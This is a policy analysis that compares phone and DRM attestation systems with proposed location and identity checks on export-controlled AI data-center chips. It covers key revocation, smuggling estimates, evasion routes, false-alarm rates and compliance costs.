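Some manufacturers failed to protect the keys. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, people trade leaked keys and use them to make altered phones appear genuine. Verifiers should reject a key once Google revokes it, but they will then also reject every honest owner's phone from the same batch. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out that before Google changed the system, those owners had to send the phone to the manufacturer to fix the problem.

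Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days. But it considers how many devices the revocation would affect, and it usually waits if the phones can securely receive new keys. A leaked key can therefore stay valid longer when more people depend on it.

The fix is called remote key provisioning. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explains that each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends only the public key to Google. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates new attestation keys and uses its permanent key to sign a request for certificates. Google checks the request and issues certificates that last for up to two months.

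The factory no longer holds private keys, so it can't lose them. Google can stop issuing certificates to phones with compromised software and resume once the phones are updated. It can also revoke a single phone's key if necessary.

The move to remote provisioning has taken years. Google introduced it with Android 12 and planned to make it mandatory in Android 13, but only phones that launch with Android 16 depend on it entirely. Google also replaced its root certificate in early 2026. Phones with remote provisioning moved to the new root by April, but older phones with factory keys must keep using the old one.

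Each of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has its own key, which avoids the problem of shared keys, but Nvidia evidently doesn't expect the chips' certificates to expire. If chips had to renew their certificates every two months, a chip that disappeared would lose its valid status without anyone having to notice and revoke its certificate. An owner who kept chips offline for security would need another way to renew their certificates.

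### When the rules change

Honest owners' devices can also fail a check because the verifier raises its standards. In May 2025, Google began to require a recent security update for its strong verdict, and estimated that the number of strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5 percent. Many of the affected phones were presumably just old. If the same share of the 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service failed a similar firmware rule, 14,500 chips would need attention at the same time.

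Widevine gives notice before some of its larger changes. Axinom's *DRM Announcements* relays a schedule for replacing Widevine's software in desktop browsers. The new version began reaching ordinary Chrome users on October 28, 2025, and Widevine revoked all earlier versions 12 weeks later, on January 20, 2026. Since 2023, it has revoked whole series of devices only on a fixed day each month, though it still revokes individual devices daily.

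Certificates can still be revoked by mistake. On June 23, 2021, license requests from many Android phones began to fail because Widevine had revoked a certificate used by phones with Android 10 and 11. Pingoru's *DRMtoday incident* (2021) reproduces the updates from a company that delivers licenses. The company's engineers first had to ask Google whether the revocation was intentional. Google reversed it, and the incident ended after almost nine hours.

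A key service for rented chips could interrupt a training run if it acted on such a mistake immediately. A fixed revocation day and a grace period for large groups of chips would reduce that risk. The grace period shouldn't apply to a single chip that responds from the wrong country.

Streaming services can also ignore a revocation. In 2024, Axinom told services that still had viewers on Windows 7 or 8 to override the revocation of old software and accept the risk. Patat and colleagues had found that almost no app followed Widevine's revocation policy. Of the ten apps they tried on a 2013 phone that no longer received updates, six played video with Widevine and a seventh played it with its own protection software.

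The services had a reason to keep accepting old phones, since refusing them would have lost customers. A cloud provider would have the same reason to keep accepting revoked chips if its largest tenant depended on them. A regulator that wants revocation to work can't leave the decision to the company that would lose income by enforcing it.

### Genuine devices working for someone else

An attacker who can get valid responses from a genuine device doesn't need a leaked key. Google warns that people who run large numbers of automated accounts commonly get valid verdicts from real phones and pass them to bots. Apple describes a compromised device that acts as a "broker" for altered apps on other devices.

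Both companies respond with per-device counts. Google can report how many verdicts an app requested on a phone in the past hour, grouped into four levels. The highest level starts at 51 for standard requests. Apple gives the developer an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for the app in the past 30 days. A family tablet might have a few, while a broker's device might have hundreds. Apple tells developers to treat the count as a reason to investigate, not as a reason to block a user.

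Counting requests would reveal less about a GPU because it would answer a regulator's checks on a fixed schedule. Checking the register for duplicate device numbers and collecting evidence inside the tenant's protected virtual machine would be more useful.

Phone attestation measures software when it loads but doesn't cover changes made while the software is running, according to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026). Nvidia's usual one-time check at startup has a similar limit.

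### Dependence on one gatekeeper

When an app requires the middle or strong label, Google effectively decides which operating systems the app's users may run. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, cannot earn either label because Google has not certified it. In 2026, GrapheneOS users reported that they could no longer control their cars with Volkswagen's app, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Volkswagen replied that the app depends on certified Android standards.

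Government apps, which are harder to replace than car apps, have drawn the same complaint. The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet enforces Play Integrity, and users reported in February 2025 that this excluded GrapheneOS, LineageOS (another alternative system), and some older phones. The EU's age-verification project drew similar criticism, including a public request titled *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*.

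Google argues that open access to the phone's security hardware prevents lock-in, because any wallet app can then generate the attestation that an issuer needs. Such access helps rival apps more than rival operating systems. A developer can check Android's hardware attestation directly and accept the signing keys of other systems, as GrapheneOS recommends. The developer then has to decide which systems to trust, and many developers would probably rather leave that to Google.

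European competition law has dealt with part of the problem. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because its contracts stopped phone makers that preinstalled its apps from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. The EU's General Court upheld that part of the decision in 2022. The Commission's decision didn't cover attestation, so it doesn't prevent a bank or carmaker from requiring Google's verdict.

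Google's 2025 changes also show how a security check can favor the verifier's other business. On recent phones, a developer now receives most of Play Integrity's optional findings only if the user installed or updated the app through Google Play. Nvidia could similarly refuse to attest chips bought second-hand or outside its partner program. If a law relies on attestation, the regulator should publish the grounds on which a chip can fail attestation and prevent the manufacturer from adding commercial ones.

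### Tracking and anonymous attestation

A key that never changes lets different services recognize the same device and combine their records about its owner. *Your DRM Can Watch You Too*, a 2023 study of Widevine in web browsers, found that many browsers gave websites a Widevine identifier without asking the user.

Remote key provisioning limits such tracking by giving each app a different key. Google also divides the work between servers, so the server that recognizes the phone doesn't see the new keys. The owner has to trust Google to keep the servers separate.

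Cryptographers had already found a way to avoid that trust. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has a permanent key that would identify its computer if the TPM used it to sign everything. In an early solution, a "privacy authority" that knew the permanent key certified temporary ones, but it could still link them to the permanent key. In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a scheme called direct anonymous attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted.

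In this scheme, the module generates a secret number, *f*, and an issuer certifies it without seeing it. When the module deals with a service, it converts the service's name into a number, *B*, and computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = *B*ᶠ

The calculation uses a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out *f* from the result. The module adds a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer certified the same *f*. The service can then verify that the module is genuine without identifying it.

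The module always gives the same service the same pseudonym, so the service can count its requests and notice a broker. Another service has a different *B* and sees an unrelated pseudonym, so the two can't match their records. If someone extracts *f* and publishes it, every service can compute the matching pseudonym and reject it, but the theft is much harder to detect if the thief keeps *f* private.

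Data centers have less need for this anonymity, since a GPU's permanent number identifies company equipment rather than a person. Intel used a related anonymous scheme for its early protected programs but replaced it with ordinary certificates for data-center processors. An export register also has to identify each chip to count it only once.

### How far the comparison holds

The differences between phones and data-center chips help a regulator in some respects and hurt it in others.

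| | Phones and video players | Data-center chips | Consequence for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Billions | More than 100,000 in Nvidia's monitoring service | A full register is practical |
| Value | Usually hundreds of dollars | About $43,000 each in Indosat's racks | Inspections cost little by comparison |
| Place | Wherever the owner goes | Racks with power and a network connection | A move or a long silence deserves an explanation |
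| Holder | Mostly private individuals | Companies with engineers and money | Attacks on the hardware are more likely |
| Party that enforces | Often a company that would lose money through fraud | A provider that the customer pays | Someone else has to check the enforcement |

The first three differences make up for some of the weaknesses of attestation. Google can't visit 100,000 phones to find the one with a copied key, but site inspections like those in Grunewald's plan make such a search practical for chips.

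The owner's resources matter more for chips than for phones. In both cases the owner may be the party under investigation, but few people who cheat at a phone game or copy films would pay for a laboratory attack. A data-center operator has the hardware for years, and a month's rental income from a few hundred chips would pay for a lot of skilled work on extracting a key.

Experience with leaked phone keys may make leaked GPU keys seem less dangerous than they are. A-SIT Plus considers the effect of leaked phone keys on most services surprisingly small. Fraudsters find it cheaper to trick people with fake messages, and traded keys often stop working within days or a couple of weeks because Google notices that many buyers are using them. An operator with an extracted GPU key would have no reason to sell it. The operator could use the key to stand in for one missing chip, at a normal rate, from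 the address listed for that chip in the register.

The practice of giving different devices different privileges carries over to chips. Many H100s can't sign a report in ordinary mode, and banning them would punish providers that bought them before anyone proposed such a rule. A regulator could let providers rent out unattested chips in small quantities and require attestation for large rentals, much as Netflix streams lower-quality video to L3 phones. The limit would have to apply to each corporate group as a whole, so that companies couldn't avoid it by splitting a large rental among subsidiaries.

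Phone systems are less helpful for identifying that group. Banks link a verified person to an attested phone to keep impostors out of an account that already has a rightful owner. The owner usually wants this too and will report a stolen phone. When a company rents chips through a front, the two cooperate, so neither would report that the wrong party was using the account.

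## Which kinds of evasion would the combination catch, and at what cost?

A company that cannot legally buy advanced AI chips can still get computing power in at least five ways. It can obtain smuggled chips, work through a front company with genuine papers, sublet chips from an honest-looking tenant, split its use among related accounts, or find a provider that helps it hide. Attestation, location checks, identity binding and metering would each expose some of these. Researchers have measured only smuggling in much detail.

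### How much smuggling there is

In the most thorough estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI calculates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate blends two calculations. One starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had uncovered about 25 percent of the total, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This assumption largely determines the result. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s from the known cases did reach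 China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and less than 190,000 at 80 percent.

The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This calculation gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on known cases gave 530,000.

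Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from CNAS (2025) and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

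The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its market calculation on the CNAS method. Juniewicz provides separate evidence from trade records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is very large, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices often record the same trade differently.

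For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s from foreign suppliers. The smuggling estimates all exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those rentals, roughly estimated at a million H100-equivalents, may be the larger problem, and location checks do little about them.

### The main cases

Two alleged schemes make up about nine-tenths of the volume in Epoch AI's list of known cases. One is the Super Micro case, in which the broker has since pleaded guilty, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company with unclear ownership, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows that none of the other 50,000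 may have reached China.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real-estate deal, acted as the buyer for GPUs bound for China. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid when the goods left the United States. A Houston warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with an invented brand. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing B300 chips entered China.

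Other cases involve hundreds of servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the March 2026 arrest of three people who allegedly signed false certifications for an order of 750 servers worth about $170 million. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in California. C4ADS found much smaller flows in public records: 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought within about six months.

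### Which check gives a signal

According to investigations summarized by Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit, before a chip can answer a landmark server. Officials would notice the loss only if they had a register of where each chip should be and a deadline for bringing it online. With a 60-day deadline, they might not learn about a missing shipment until two months after it was due. If an owner installed the chips and later moved them, a daily check could raise an alarm within about a day.

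Other methods have to cover chips in transit. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

A front company with genuine papers may buy chips or rent them. If it buys chips and sends them to China, the location check works as it does for any other smuggler. If the chips stay where they are, only the identity check can reveal the problem. It could do so before the sale if the ownership data is current. Otherwise, it might not do so until months later, when the customer's credential is due for renewal.

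Comparing an order with the buyer's business can also help. A realtor with no completed deals has little obvious need for data-center GPUs. The same was true of the Indian pharmaceutical company through which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia, according to AI Frontiers' account of a Bloomberg report. However, Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison as low in effectiveness, because a well-funded buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible business. They rate thorough KYC checks as medium. Both ratings are their own judgments rather than test results.

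A tenant who resells access is harder to catch, because every record about the chips can be accurate. CBS News found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold Nvidia chips on to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A usage record might show that a small software firm kept thousands of chips busy all month, and the firm's accounts might contain undeclared rental income. Binding would help mainly after the resale was discovered. If the tenant had signed a statement that it would not resell, investigators would have evidence of a false statement as well as suspicious usage.

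Identity binding does the most to expose use split among related accounts. A register could combine the accounts as soon as their credentials carried the same parent code. For Alder and Birch, the two invented customers with one hidden parent, that didn't happen until late May. Metering would show how much work the accounts had done, but that information could be six months old if providers reported usage only twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

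A complicit provider and its customer can agree on false records. Detecting this would require an audit like the earlier one of 10,000 chips, or meter readings that the chip itself signs.

The table below assumes that BIS has a chip register with installation deadlines and that providers submit signed allocation records. No such system exists yet, so the entries are judgments about how it would perform.

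| Evasion | Genuineness | Place | Identity binding | Metering | How soon | Left for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Exposes dummies during an inspection | Strong, through wrong or missing answers | Little | Little | About a day after installation, or at the installation deadline | Who moved the chips, and whether silent ones are only broken |
| Front company with genuine papers | None | Only if the chips move | Moderate, if ownership data is good | Weak | Before the sale, or at the next renewal | Who really owns and directs the company |
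| Tenant who resells access | None | None | Weak, but creates a signed promise | Weak to moderate | After a billing period or an audit | Contracts, payments and the actual users |
| Use split among related accounts | Stops double counting of chips | None | Strong once the common parent is known | Adds the total amount of work | At once, or at the next ownership search | Whether the accounts worked together |
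| Complicit provider | Exposes substituted chips | Exposes chips missing from the site | Weak, since both signers may lie | Strong if the chip signs, weak if the provider does | At the next audit | Nearly everything, starting with independent records |

The combination works best against large-scale smuggling, which accounts for most of the known evasion by volume. It adds least protection against resale and complicit providers, which would become more attractive if smuggling became harder.

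### After an alarm

An alarm only gives officials a reason to investigate. Suppose a location service covers 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the service flags 95 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False alarms: 99,000 × 0.01 = 990

Slightly less than half of the 1,940 alarms would be correct, and the service would miss 50 diverted chips. The share of correct alarms would fall to 9 percent if smugglers had diverted 0.1 percent of the chips, and rise to 91 percent if they had diverted 10 percent.

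The actual share of chips that have been smuggled is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is nearly 7 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, though the estimate also includes older models. The share is probably much lower among chips enrolled in a monitoring service, because companies that enroll their chips are less likely to have diverted them.

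BIS would struggle to visit the site of every alarm. The agency makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. At five visits a week for 50 weeks a year, that officer would need almost eight years to follow up 1,940 alarms.

Staffing is a bigger obstacle to these visits than money. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald. At about $3,000 per inspection, the figure implied by Grunewald's plan for private auditors, 1,940 visits would cost $5.8 million, or 1.3 percent of the request. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be less than 7 percent of the request. But BIS has many other expenses, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be short of resources even with the requested budget. They suggest using language models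 for much of the document review.

Officials could also group the alarms by building and buyer. If one buyer had diverted all 1,000 chips, the 950 true alarms would all concern that buyer. Many false alarms might come from a few sites where someone had changed a firewall. The number of suspicious sites is therefore a better measure of the workload than the number of alarms.

If false alarms were independent, repeating the check would leave about 10 of the 990 false alarms and 900 of the 950 true ones. In practice, a network detour that caused one false alarm would often cause the next. An error rate should also specify a time period, because a service that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest chips every day would produce 990 false alarms a day, and officials would soon ignore them.

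BIS also has to be willing to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly spent months delaying a decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on November 23. Officials already had a lead, and a location alarm might not have made them act sooner.

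CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. By that standard, a service that misses 50 of 1,000 diverted chips could still be very useful. Feldgoise acknowledges that no one knows how many smugglers it would deter.

### Costs for providers and customers

The landmark servers would probably be one of the cheaper parts of a combined system. Providers would also have to connect their billing, login and allocation software to the verifier and the register, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what that would cost.

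Much of the cost would be about the same for a small provider as for a large one. If integration and compliance staff cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 100,000 chips would pay $5 per chip, while one with 500 chips would pay $1,000. A size threshold could exempt small providers, but the register would then have to add up each customer's use across the exempt companies. Otherwise, splitting a large rental among them would be an obvious way to evade the checks.

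At the reported B300 price of $7.19 an hour, a provider also loses about $88,000 in rent for every day that 512 chips sit idle because of a pending identity check or a failed attestation. Providers could avoid most of this loss by checking regular customers in advance.

Isolated data centers, which have no outside network connection, cannot answer a landmark server. Some military and medical customers have good reason to want this isolation. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits instead. An auditor could have the chips sign nonces during a visit but would not know what happened to the chips between visits. These sites would therefore need more frequent or less predictable audits.

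Customers may also worry about secrecy. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* warns of two new targets for attackers: the network of landmark servers, and the protected part of the chip if manufacturers modify it to sign location checks. It argues that adding a network path to the protected part would defeat the purpose of isolating it. This concern about the chip is strongest for new firmware. Nvidia's GPUs already sign nonces that the server relays to them, and a location check could use the same path without giving the chip its own network connection. The concern about the landmark servers is harder to dismiss, because an attack that slowed or disabled them could set off thousands of false alarms.

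Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, replies that a delay-based check protects customers' privacy, but that argument doesn't cover the allocation and usage records that a combined system would also hold.

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that responsible US companies would bear most of these costs while sophisticated smugglers adapted. He is partly right, because every honest provider would have to pay for the system, but they also bear costs under the present approach, for example when a server builder suspends shipments to a whole region. Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud infrastructure. Identity binding and usage records would support the vetting and the monitoring.

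### Would exports rise or fall?

The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, asked Congress in July 2025 to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. Critics also fear that foreign buyers would distrust tracked American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei.

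Huawei's limited production makes a large shift unlikely soon. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the company aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund puts its capacity at only 200,000 AI chips a year. Chinese demand could absorb all of either output. The risk will grow if Huawei's output and quality improve. It is probably greater for a system that records customers and their work than for one that records only countries.

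Supporters reply that verification would let the government approve more exports. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without it, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and generous approvals that allow large-scale diversion. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* cites a precedent in which BIS made a special authorization for data centers conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and named delay-based checks as one possible method. The authorization was part of the Biden administration's worldwide chip controls, which the Trump administration dropped.

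The argument is more relevant now that exports to Malaysia and four other countries generally require a license. A Malaysian provider that could prove where its chips were and who rented them would have a better case for approval. Proof of location alone would probably not be enough, because BIS is also concerned about remote use by Chinese companies.

Verification would not increase exports if license applications still waited in a queue. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow the administration's effort to expand chip exports, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* adds that more licensed trade will require more resources for monitoring. The Chip Security Act, as drafted in 2025, contains requirements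 for exporters, but supporters' promise would be more convincing if BIS committed in return to faster decisions, or a license exception, for buyers that accepted the checks.

The value of the combination also depends on US policy toward China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only if Washington wants to restrict Chinese access to chips. Rhodium Group, however, considers closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental a prerequisite for both scenarios it modeled, one in which Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large US cloud companies and another with strict controls. It projects that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 exports to China, would increase the US lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's total to 12 times. It does not estimate how much of that increase would come from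 better verification.

### Chips beyond the system's reach

Older chips are the largest gap among Nvidia's products. By October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Hopper chips do not reliably sign reports because many operators run them in ordinary mode, and the older A100s lack confidential-computing mode. The gap will shrink as operators replace old chips, and smugglers are already moving newer models. Epoch AI assumes that the chips smuggled in 2025 were roughly half Blackwells and half H100s.

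A new export requirement would also come too late for chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install firmware that reports a location or to connect the chips to a landmark server. If Epoch AI's median is right, no technical check would cover the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, and officials could learn about them only through intelligence, informants or the models trained on them.

Nvidia supplies just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. For Google's and Amazon's chips, a regulator would depend mostly on the companies' own records. R Street Institute notes that some export-controlled chips lack the protected hardware that a signed location check needs. For those, BIS would have to rely on inspections and paperwork.

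The system does not cover Chinese-made chips. This matters little for US export controls, which are meant to keep American technology out of China. A treaty that limited large training runs would have to count Huawei's chips as well, and it could do so only if China accepted inspections or Huawei issued device certificates that other governments trusted.
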